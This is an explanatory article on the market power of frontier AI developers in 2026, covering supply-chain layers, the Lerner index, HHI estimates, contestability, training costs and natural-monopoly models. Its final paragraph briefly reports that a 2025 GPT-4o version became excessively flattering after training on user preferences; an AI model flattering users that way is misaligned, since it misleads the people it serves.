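# Market power of frontier AI developers and their expansion into other industries

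## The companies, the supply chain and the meaning of market power

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. They make foundation models, large models that learn from broad data and that a buyer can adapt to many uses. At first these companies mostly ran chatbots and rented their models to other businesses. Some of them now also sell finished products in fields where their own customers work, such as law and finance. Could a few developers stay ahead of everyone else and then take over work that other industries do today? (In the most extreme version, Anthropic ends up as the only private company left.)

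The question contains three separate claims:

- a lead in AI models lasts, because rivals do not catch up;
- a lead in models carries over into other markets, such as legal services;
- the result harms customers, rivals or the public.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. Nvidia's lead in chips has stayed mostly in its own market. The company designs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at 90 per cent in 2023, yet Nvidia has not replaced the cloud companies that buy its chips. A lead could also carry over into another industry without lasting. A developer might be ahead for only six months, sign up law firms on long contracts in that time, and keep them after rivals' models have become just as good.

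Harm is a separate question from expansion into other industries. If a developer won half the market for contract review by doing better work for less money, clients would gain and some law firms would lose. A developer that never entered the legal market could still do harm by raising the price of its model for everybody. Concentration could also have a benefit. Korinek and Vipra point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that developers under less competitive pressure might release products less hastily and spend more on safety.

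### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Its most direct rival is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI is private, and investors value it at about $1.25 trillion. International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* (2026) also lists Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. Google makes the Gemini models. Elon Musk's xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX earlier in 2026, makes the Grok chatbot. Meta builds models mostly to strengthen its advertising and social media businesses. Microsoft offers AI tools across its software products and is OpenAI's largest partner. All six companies are American. According to the OECD, the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

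Some of these companies own stakes in others. Google owns about 13.7 per cent of Anthropic, and Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Google's, owns about 14.7 per cent. When a corporate customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses a sale but owns part of the company that gained it. That should make Google less willing to start a price war, though probably not by much.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong reason to look beyond their present customers. *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, Minval Politika's Russian-language retelling of an article in *The Economist*, reports that their sales of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) depend on a few very large clients, and mostly on software engineers within those clients. Yet Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, forecasts that the company's annual revenue will rise from $53 billion in 2026 to $636 billion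 in 2030. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, expects $414 billion for 2030. Programmers alone seem unlikely to generate either figure, and both companies are trying to spread agents to every kind of knowledge work.

### From chips to clients

A lawyer who has to check a long lease might use software from an application company, which builds its product on someone else's model. The law firm pays the application company a monthly fee. The lawyer uploads the lease and asks which clauses depart from the client's usual terms. The application adds its own instructions and the firm's template, then sends everything to a frontier developer's model through an API, the interface through which other companies pay to use the model in their own software. The model runs in a data centre, often a cloud company's, on chips from a designer such as Nvidia. This step, running a trained model to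 produce answers, is called inference. The answer returns through the API, the application turns it into a marked-up lease, and the lawyer checks the result and bills the client.

Money flows in the other direction, from the client to the law firm, then to the application company, the developer, the cloud company and the chip designer. Economists call the suppliers of inputs "upstream" and the firms nearer the final customer "downstream". The OECD sees a different risk to competition at each layer.

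| Layer | Part in the lease review | Risks the OECD lists |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that do the calculation | Few suppliers; better access for large or integrated buyers |
| Cloud | Data centres that house the chips | Bundling; preferential prices; use of cloud power in nearby AI markets |
| Data | Text for training; the firm's own documents | Exclusive deals that keep valuable data from rivals |
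| Foundation models | Reading the lease and drafting comments | Few developers; selective access to the best models |
| Applications | The screen the lawyer sees, templates, checks | Lock-in; default settings; exclusive partnerships |

A company is vertically integrated when it operates at several stages of such a chain. If the developer in the example launched its own lease-review product, it would compete with the application company while still supplying it. Several companies made moves of this kind in 2026. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models, for $12.93 billion. Google, which had developed its own chips mainly for internal use, announced nearly 100 outside customers for them. Microsoft began running its Copilot assistant on its own chip. Apple, by contrast, chose to base its future models on Google's Gemini.

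Vertical integration can benefit customers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the economist Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each selling to the next, charges more and produces less than one integrated firm would. For example, suppose each lease review costs $20 to run, and law firms would buy 100 reviews if they were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. A monopolist that owned both the model and the application would charge $60 and sell 40 reviews. If two separate monopolists owned them, the developer would charge the application company $60 per review, the application company would add its own $20 margin and charge law firms $80, and sales would fall to 20. Integration removes this second margin, so it helps much less when application companies already compete hard and have little margin to remove.

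The danger, however, is foreclosure, which means using control of an input to deny rivals access or give them worse terms. The developer might delay the application company's access to new models or charge it more. The law firm could end up with a lower bill or with only one supplier, depending largely on whether the application company can switch to another model.

### Market power and the Lerner index

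Market power is the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing the business to rivals. Small amounts are common. A dry cleaner has some because a few customers will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. That example comes from *Competition And Monopoly*, a 2008 Justice Department report. The department withdrew it the next year, but it remains a convenient guide to what American courts had decided by then.

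The economist Abba Lerner proposed the standard measure in 1934, while still a graduate student:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The index, L, is 0 when price equals marginal cost and approaches 1 as the gap widens. A profit-maximising firm will raise its price until the extra money on each sale no longer makes up for the sales it loses. At that point L = 1/ε, where ε is the percentage of its sales the firm would lose if it raised its price by one per cent. If customers can easily go elsewhere, ε is large and L is small.

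In a 1995 case about Kodak's photographic film, the Justice Department's expert estimated ε at 2, which makes L equal to 0.5 and the price twice the marginal cost. The department argued that this showed market power, but the court disagreed. Elzinga and Mills's *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power* explains that the court found Kodak's film business had enormous expenses that short-run marginal cost leaves out.

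The same problem is worse for software, and it is likely to be worse still for AI models. Korinek and Vipra describe a business with high fixed costs of training and very low marginal costs of use. A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $2 on inference for each unit it sells. It sells 250 million units at $6 each. L is (6 − 2)/6, or about 0.67, which is higher than Kodak's. But the $4 margin on 250 million units brings in $1 billion, which covers the training and leaves no profit. If the developer cut its price to marginal cost, it would lose the full $1 billion it spent on training.

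The marginal cost of an AI model is unclear. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 by the middle of November. Many were light versions of larger models. Still, if a developer has to keep training new models to retain its customers, training starts to look like a running cost, and the margin over inference costs overstates the developer's market power. The Justice Department thought long-run marginal cost would be a better measure in principle, but that the data would rarely exist. Bundling also makes the formula hard to apply, because an AI assistant inside an office suite may have no separate price.

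A high Lerner index is weak evidence by itself that an AI developer has market power. The evidence would be stronger if the developer's margins rose after rivals fell behind and no new costs explained the increase.

### Concentration and the HHI

Because margins are hard to interpret, competition agencies usually begin with market shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many small firms to 10,000 for a single seller. Five firms of equal size give 2,000, and six give 1,667. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

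The Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued jointly with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, defines a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800, the equivalent of about five and a half equal firms. If a merger leaves a market above that line and adds more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition, and the companies have to show otherwise. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so a firm with 20 per cent that buys one with 5 per cent adds 200 points. After the change of administration, Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told staff as FTC chairman that the guidelines still applied, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as current.

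Defining a market is harder than calculating its concentration. The OECD reports that the three major cloud providers had 74 per cent of the global market in 2023. However that share is divided among them, the sum of their squared shares is at least 1,825, which is above the concentration threshold. Akimitsu calculates 1,410 for cloud, which is below it. The two figures probably cover different years or define the market differently, but they would lead a regulator to opposite conclusions. The same problem arises with AI models, which many companies sell, although only a few may sell models that can handle a long and difficult legal task.

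Even a correct market share is not the same thing as market power. Elzinga and Mills discuss a version of the Lerner index, which the legal scholars Landes and Posner made well known in 1981, for one large firm among many small rivals:

L = s / (ε_m + ε_r(1 − s))

Here s is the large firm's share, ε_m measures how much total demand falls when the price rises, and ε_r measures how much rivals expand their output. Take a firm with 60 per cent of the market and set ε_m at 1. If rivals cannot expand at all, L is 0.6 and the firm charges two and a half times its marginal cost. If ε_r is 5, L drops to 0.2 and the firm, with the same share, charges only 1.25 times its marginal cost. The formula assumes that everyone sells the same product, which is not true of AI models, but it shows why the speed of imitation matters as much as today's shares.

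### Contestability

Companies that have not yet entered a market can also hold prices down. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defined a contestable market as one where entry is absolutely free and exit costs nothing. Entry can be free in this sense even if it is expensive, as long as the newcomer has no disadvantage in technology or in customers' eyes compared with the incumbent. Exit costs nothing if the newcomer can recover what it spent to enter. Under those conditions, any excess profit attracts what Baumol called hit-and-run entry, in which a rival undercuts the incumbent's price, collects its gains and leaves before the incumbent can respond.

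Even a monopolist in a perfectly contestable market therefore earns no more than a normal profit. The developer in the earlier example could not charge more than $6. If it charged $7, another company would train an equivalent model, sell at $6.50 and take its customers.

Baumol stressed that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and the market for building frontier models seems far from it. A developer that leaves the market can resell its chips, but the money it spent training a model nobody wants is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover. An application company can enter more easily because it rents its model and can start small, but it depends on the developer for access. Korinek and Vipra think that the barriers to making the best models push towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. They therefore want regulators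 to preserve the threat of entry even if only one or a few producers remain. The OECD uses "contestable" more loosely, for markets with low switching costs, few gatekeepers and no exclusionary behaviour. This definition is more useful for AI because no AI market would meet Baumol's.

### Monopoly in law and power in politics

American courts require monopoly power, which the FTC describes as significant and durable market power. They typically do not find it in a firm with less than half of sales, and some have required a much larger share. In a 1945 case about the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 per cent was enough, 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful, and 33 per cent was certainly too little. Even a large share will probably not suffice if new firms could enter and constrain the leader.

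Having a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States. Unlawful monopolisation also requires improper conduct to gain or keep the monopoly, so a company that wins one with a better product has not broken the law. Microsoft broke the law by how it protected its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers, for instance by including its own browser with every copy of Windows and making rival browsers technically difficult to use. A developer that beats law firms on quality and price is therefore in a very different legal position from one that cuts off an application company to protect its own legal product.

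Political power, the ability to shape laws and government decisions, is also distinct from market power. Akimitsu cites an argument by the economist Luigi Zingales that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market position. The OECD likewise warns that dominant companies could unduly influence regulation. But political power does not require a monopoly. A developer with a fifth of the market could have great influence over a government that relies on its models, and neither the Lerner index nor the HHI measures that influence.

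## How concentrated the market for AI models is today

Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of those shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the HHI is 3,000. That is well above the American agencies' threshold of 1,800, and is the same HHI as a market with about 3.3 firms of equal size. For AI models, the result depends heavily on what the shares measure. OpenAI has by far the most users, Anthropic has more revenue, and on some platforms cheap Chinese models process much of the text.

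### Consumers

ChatGPT leads among consumers, but estimates of its lead vary widely. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) cites figures from the traffic analyst Similarweb showing that ChatGPT had 56.4 per cent of browser visits to AI assistants in September 2026, Gemini 25.0 per cent and Claude 9.6 per cent. ChatGPT's share was down from 71.8 per cent in October 2025. Its visits rose slightly during 2026, but visits to Gemini and Claude grew much faster. The decline in its share may have stopped, since Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* reports that ChatGPT has regained almost three percentage points since April.

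The marketing agency Graphite also used Similarweb's data and estimated that ChatGPT had 81.4 per cent of AI assistant traffic, Claude 6.8 per cent and Gemini 5 per cent. According to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), Graphite included mobile apps as well as websites. ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September by Graphite's count and 5.9 billion browser visits by Similarweb's, so about nine-tenths of its use seems to happen in the app. Neither count captures Google's position well, because Google now puts AI-written answers on 62 per cent of American searches, and people who read them use Google's AI without visiting Gemini.

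### Businesses

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 85,000 American businesses, so it can see which of them pay for AI. It does not develop models and has less of a stake in how AI developers rank than Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Menlo's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) relied on a survey of 150 technical leaders.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8 per cent of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 6.3 per cent paid xAI (now SpaceXAI). A year earlier, OpenAI's figure was the same and Anthropic's was 16.6 per cent, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

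These percentages cannot be used to calculate an HHI, because a business that pays two developers counts twice. Only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or half of the buyers, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer with accounts at both can move work between them fairly easily.

Counting customers also hides how much their spending varies. *AI adoption in 2026* explains that a business counts as an adopter if it makes any payment during the month (Benaich, 2026). Yet 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue on Ramp, and Kharazian finds that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. They spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm.

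### Text, spending and revenue

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Vercel, which helps programmers build and run web applications, operates a gateway that connects those applications to hundreds of models. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that in August 2026 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14 per cent of the spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 64 per cent of the spending. These figures imply that a token from a closed model cost, on average, nearly eight times as much as one from an open model.

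The gap probably arises because customers give easy bulk work to cheap models and hard work to expensive ones. In July the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that the gateway's customers used for coding, while Anthropic collected more than four-fifths of the money, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). A competition authority might treat the two kinds of work as separate markets. If so, the relevant figure for Anthropic would be its share of spending on closed models, which was about 74 per cent in August.

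Anthropic's lead on the gateway has since shrunk. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports from Vercel's November index that Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December to about 32 per cent, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9 to 15 per cent. Open models account for some of the change, since their share reached about 23 per cent in September, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Ramp's data show a smaller change, with spending on Anthropic's tokens falling 13 per cent in September and rising 0.5 per cent in October.

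Vercel's customers are not typical, since the gateway's main attraction is easy switching. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that only 5.8 per cent of the AI-buying businesses on Ramp used platforms that offer many models in June, and that 96.4 per cent of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Vercel's index also ignores discounts, because it values every request at list price. The gateway's data are therefore better evidence of how customers behave when switching is easy than of any developer's share of the whole market.

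Revenue would be a better basis for market shares if every seller published it. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI had about $10 billion (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). If these two were the whole market, the HHI would be about 5,300. If many other firms, each with a small share, together earned another $27 billion, it would be about 1,300. The OECD says data on market shares are hard to obtain, and bundling makes the problem worse.

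### Akimitsu's three indices

Akimitsu obtains one of the lowest figures, 1,149, from usage on OpenRouter, another platform that routes requests to many models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19 per cent and no other provider reached 16 per cent. The calculation omits the squares of the smallest providers' shares, so the true index for the platform is slightly higher. A larger problem is that the data exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, which is very different from the pattern of payments on Ramp.

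For a second index, Akimitsu counts how many frontier models each organisation released, using a list from the research group Epoch AI. The result for 2025 is about 490, roughly what 20 firms with equal shares would produce. Because a model that nobody uses counts as much as one with a billion users, the index shows how many organisations can build such models but is weak evidence of who sells them.

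Grouping the same kind of list by country gives a third index, which is 5,539 for 2026 but covers only 23 models released through July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones released 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. That is still highly concentrated. Concentration by country matters more to a government that fears losing access to foreign AI than to a law firm in Chicago, which can choose among several American developers.

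The table puts the other measures on the same scale by squaring the published shares. Its entries for spending on Vercel's gateway are minimums because they include only Anthropic's share in August and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares in November.

| What the shares measure | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and app sessions, six assistants | July–September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81.4% | about 6,700 |
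| Browser visits, seven assistants | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.4% | about 3,900 |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway | August 2026 | Anthropic, 64% | at least 4,100 |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway | November 2026 index | Anthropic, about 32% | at least 1,250 |
| Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released, by firm | 2025 | not published | about 490 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2025 | China, 48% | just over 4,000 |

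The consumer market looks highly concentrated by either measure. The business market is harder to judge, but the two lowest indices are weak evidence that it is unconcentrated, because one excludes most paying customers and the other doesn't count customers at all.

### Entry and falling prices

The OECD finds more signs of competition when it looks at change over time. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The brief also compares each model's price per token with its quality, measured by a weighted index of scores on common benchmarks (standard tests). A model is on the "AI Economic Frontier" if no other model offers better quality for the same price or less. The number of developers on this frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years,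 and a place on it lasts only a few months. Citing Demirer and colleagues' *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), the OECD adds that this turnover affects both large incumbents and specialised AI companies.

The count of eight developers on the frontier doesn't measure how closely they compete. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs $25 per million tokens, model B scores 70 and costs $5, and model C scores 60 and costs $6. A and B are on the frontier, and C is not, because B is both better and cheaper. But A and B hardly compete for a task that needs a score of 85. The eight developers could be close rivals, or they could be spread over eight levels of quality with little competition at the top. The OECD itself still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

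Its index of quality-adjusted prices, which counts a better model at the old price as a price cut, fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6 per cent a month. Prices fell sharply in every segment, including coding and agents.

Lower prices help customers, but they do not prove that competition caused the fall. A monopolist also cuts its price when its costs drop, though by less than competing firms would. In the earlier lease-review example, a single owner with costs of $20 per review charged $60. If the cost fell to $10, it would charge $55, passing on only half of the saving. Better chips and more efficient models have presumably cut costs a great deal since 2024, so the price index is more informative alongside developers' margins.

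### The cost of a finished task

A customer cares about the cost of a finished lease review more than the price of a token. If the customer simply repeats a failed attempt until one succeeds, the expected cost is:

cost per finished task = p × T / s

Here p is the price per token, T is the number of tokens per attempt and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The price per token can fall while the cost of a task rises, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots as they plan, open files, check their work and try again. The OECD says that agents raise usage by orders of magnitude. On Vercel's gateway, Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for agent work, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. If the price per token is 80 per cent lower and a task uses twelve times as many tokens, the task costs 2.4 times as much, though the customer may be getting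 much more work done.

The cost of a task also depends on how often the model succeeds. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that token prices are almost useless for judging what a task costs. In July, list prices for a million tokens of output ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5. A hypothetical model priced at $25 per million tokens that uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten would cost about $2.78 per completed task. A model priced at $6 that uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds three times in ten would cost $4, not counting the work of catching its failures.

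A high price per token can therefore be good value, and is not by itself a sign of market power.

### Price cuts, margins and losses

Developers have recently cut prices. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagship models in September. The telecoms company AT&T already ran about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wanted to reach 70 per cent within a year. On Ramp, the average price per million tokens fell 21 per cent in one month in the autumn. Businesses that had seen or signed contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic told Ramp Economics Lab that customers had the stronger negotiating position (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*).

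Lower prices have hurt Anthropic only modestly so far. Nolan reports from the company's share-sale filing that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5 per cent of a quarter's revenue. Revenue still grew 47 per cent.

Anthropic's computing bill gives a rough estimate of its margins. Spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This implies a total of about $18.8 billion against revenue of $33.2 billion, which leaves roughly 43 cents of each dollar after all computing, including whatever was spent on training new models. The margin over inference alone must be larger, so if inference is the main marginal cost, the Lerner index is probably above 0.4.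 As with Kodak's film, though, much of that margin has to cover costs that the index doesn't include.

After those other costs, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, following a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan attributes the loss to expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

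The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the notes it owes also rise in value, and accountants record that increase as a loss. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

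OpenAI is in a weaker financial position despite its lead in users. Freedom Bunker reports that it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion for the quarter on revenue of about $10 billion. More than half of that revenue came from businesses. The rest comes to at most about $4 per quarter for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. A large share of users is evidently not enough to make a company profitable, at least while most of them pay nothing and can use a rival's app for free.

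Still, losses do not rule out market power. A developer might earn $10 billion from a model that costs $4 billion to run and spend $8 billion on the next one. It would lose $2 billion even though its customers pay two and a half times the running cost. A developer may also keep prices low while customers are choosing a supplier, then raise them once leaving becomes difficult. Suppliers of scarce computing power may also be able to take much of the profit.

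Market power is easier to judge from what customers do when a developer is expensive and they are free to leave. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code. Between June and July, Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times other developers' average, and Vercel found that it still collected 65 per cent of spending. This looks like market power based on quality rather than lock-in, though it may have been brief. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and by November Anthropic's share of spending was about half its July level. Clubic reports that three in four teams using a model moved to another within a month of its peak, and that six in ten of those that switched changed developer.

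Large companies may find it harder to switch developers in future. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter, more than half of the customers that brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025. A company that has trained its staff on those applications and connected its documents to them will need to change much more than one line of code to leave.

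## Training costs, computing power and the suppliers who control it

A market is a natural monopoly if costs in it are subadditive:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q. The condition means that one firm can produce the total more cheaply than two firms, however they divide it. The hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on training and $2 per unit on inference meets this condition. It can supply 250 million units for $1.5 billion. Two developers sharing that market would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $2.5 billion.

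Any business with a fixed cost and a constant cost per unit meets this definition, so nearly all software counts as a natural monopoly. The definition doesn't measure how large the duplicated cost is relative to the market. An extra $1 billion that would be a heavy burden in a market worth $2 billion is trivial in one worth $500 billion.

### The case for natural monopoly

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that spending on computing power for leading models has roughly tripled every year for 15 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost nearly $3 billion in three years. As costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

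Economies of scope arise when one firm can make several products more cheaply than specialists can. The same AI model can correct prose, plan a holiday and check computer code, with only a small extra cost to adapt it to each use. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and $50 million to adapt to each industry. Serving ten industries then costs $1.5 billion. Ten specialists that each trained their own model for $300 million would spend $3 billion in total, and the general developer could enter an eleventh industry for another $50 million. This is one reason to expect frontier developers to expand into their customers' industries.

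Data and talent are scarce too. Large technology companies have emails, videos and search records that nobody else can train on, while many websites now block the programs that collect text for AI training. Researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and other good researchers around them, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave a market leader.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make a similar argument, which *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes and disputes. According to this argument, the leading companies raise enough money for training runs that are too expensive for rivals to risk matching. They then offer the models cheaply or free, attract huge numbers of users, and train the next model on what those users do.

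Goldstein and Salib's reply about capacity is weaker than their argument about the size of the market. They argue that a factory that makes all the world's ping-pong balls looks like a natural monopoly, but once it is full, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison works poorly for AI models because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its trained model to another data centre, whereas a second firm would have to train its own.

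### How many developers a market can support

Economists use free-entry models to compare fixed costs with the size of a market. In a Cournot model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take it all. This fits AI moderately well because developers book most of their computing power long before they sell it. If n identical firms face linear demand, P = a − bQ, and a constant marginal cost c, each one's profit before fixed costs is:

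S / (n + 1)²

S measures the size of the market and equals (a − c)²/b. Firms enter until this profit only just covers the fixed cost, F, which gives:

n = √(S/F) − 1

If the market size S is 400 and the training cost F is 4, the market supports nine firms. If F rises to 16, the market supports only four. If S then grows to 1,600, the market supports nine again. In this model, the number of developers falls if training costs grow faster than expected profits and rises if they grow more slowly. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

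The model also shows that customers can be much better off with several suppliers, even in a natural monopoly. When S is 400 and F is 16, four firms spend 64 on fixed costs where one would spend 16. Because of this duplication, the total gains for buyers and sellers combined are 128 with four firms, slightly less than the 134 with an unregulated monopolist. But buyers get all of the gains when there are four firms, compared with only 50 under the monopolist.

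The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete. If models were identical and every customer bought the cheapest, two developers would undercut each other until the price equalled marginal cost. Neither would recover its training costs, and a rival that expected this would stay out. Korinek and Vipra thought in late 2024 that pricing was close to this extreme. Differences between models reduce price competition. Goldstein and Salib expect some customers to keep paying for more than one model, as many businesses on Ramp already do.

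A developer chooses its training budget, although so far F has been a fixed number, like the cost of the smallest efficient factory. The economist John Sutton used the term "endogenous sunk cost" for money that a firm chooses to spend on research or advertising to make its product more attractive and cannot get back. Firms spend more in this way when the market is larger. A developer with twice as many customers, for example, can spread the cost of a better model over twice as many sales. Its rivals must then match the spending or settle for customers who don't need the best model.

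In that case a larger market does not necessarily support more firms at the top. If S rises from 400 to 1,600 and F rises from 16 to 64, the market still supports four firms, and the same is true if both quadruple again. Many cheaper suppliers may survive below those four. This resembles the present market, where the OECD counts 47 developers of language models but few sell models for the hardest work.

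### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Goldstein and Salib think training costs are small compared with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. They add that, a few months later, imitators can train a nearly equal model for much less money.

A single training run is only part of the cost of staying at the frontier. Developers also pay for experiments that never become products, and they start on the next model before the last one has earned back its cost. Anthropic's IPO filing gives a better idea of the total. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which estimated the third row from the filing.

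| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Computing for training and research cost more than all of Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 and a little over a third of it a year later. This supports Goldstein and Salib, although Anthropic was also taking customers from rivals, so its revenue grew faster than the market did.

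The last row also allows a better estimate of Anthropic's Lerner index than the earlier one of above 0.4. In the first half of 2026, the index was about 0.85 if serving customers is the main marginal cost, or about 0.66 if payments to resellers and marketing are also counted as marginal costs. Some of that margin probably came from scarcity, since Anthropic had more demand than its computing power could serve.

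A rough calculation suggests that the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI could support six such developers of equal size. This assumes that staying at the frontier takes $12 billion of research computing a year, about twice Anthropic's half-year figure, and that a developer keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, resellers and marketing. Each developer would then need about $18 billion of annual revenue to cover its research computing. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. Google and others also have revenue, which this calculation leaves out. But six developers would compete harder than two and keep less than 66 cents, and they would also have salaries to pay.

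The larger problem is that the estimate's $12 billion figure is already out of date. Anthropic's total computing bill was about $9.8 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half, although part of the increase went to serving customers. If spending on research computing doubled and revenue did not, the same $108 billion would support three developers.

### Do more users make a better model?

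The leader may also have an advantage that rivals cannot buy. More users produce more conversations for the developer to train on, and the better model attracts still more users. In Zhang and Zhang's economic model of this process (*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, 2026), competition among equals breaks down if developers learn from new data faster than old data loses its value.

In a simplified version, one developer is slightly ahead of another but loses 10 per cent of its lead each month as its data ages. If its extra users supply enough new data to add back 15 per cent, the lead grows by 5 per cent a month and more than triples in two years. If they add back only 5 per cent, the lead shrinks to less than a third of its original size over the same period. A small difference in the value of user data can therefore determine whether the market becomes a monopoly or laggards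 catch up. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a feedback loop can even favour the laggard if each extra piece of data helps less than the one before.

Goldstein and Salib argue that user data now matters little, because developers improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require customers. Engineers build a virtual environment full of problems whose answers a computer can check. The model tries each problem many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right answers. Too much training on users' preferences can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

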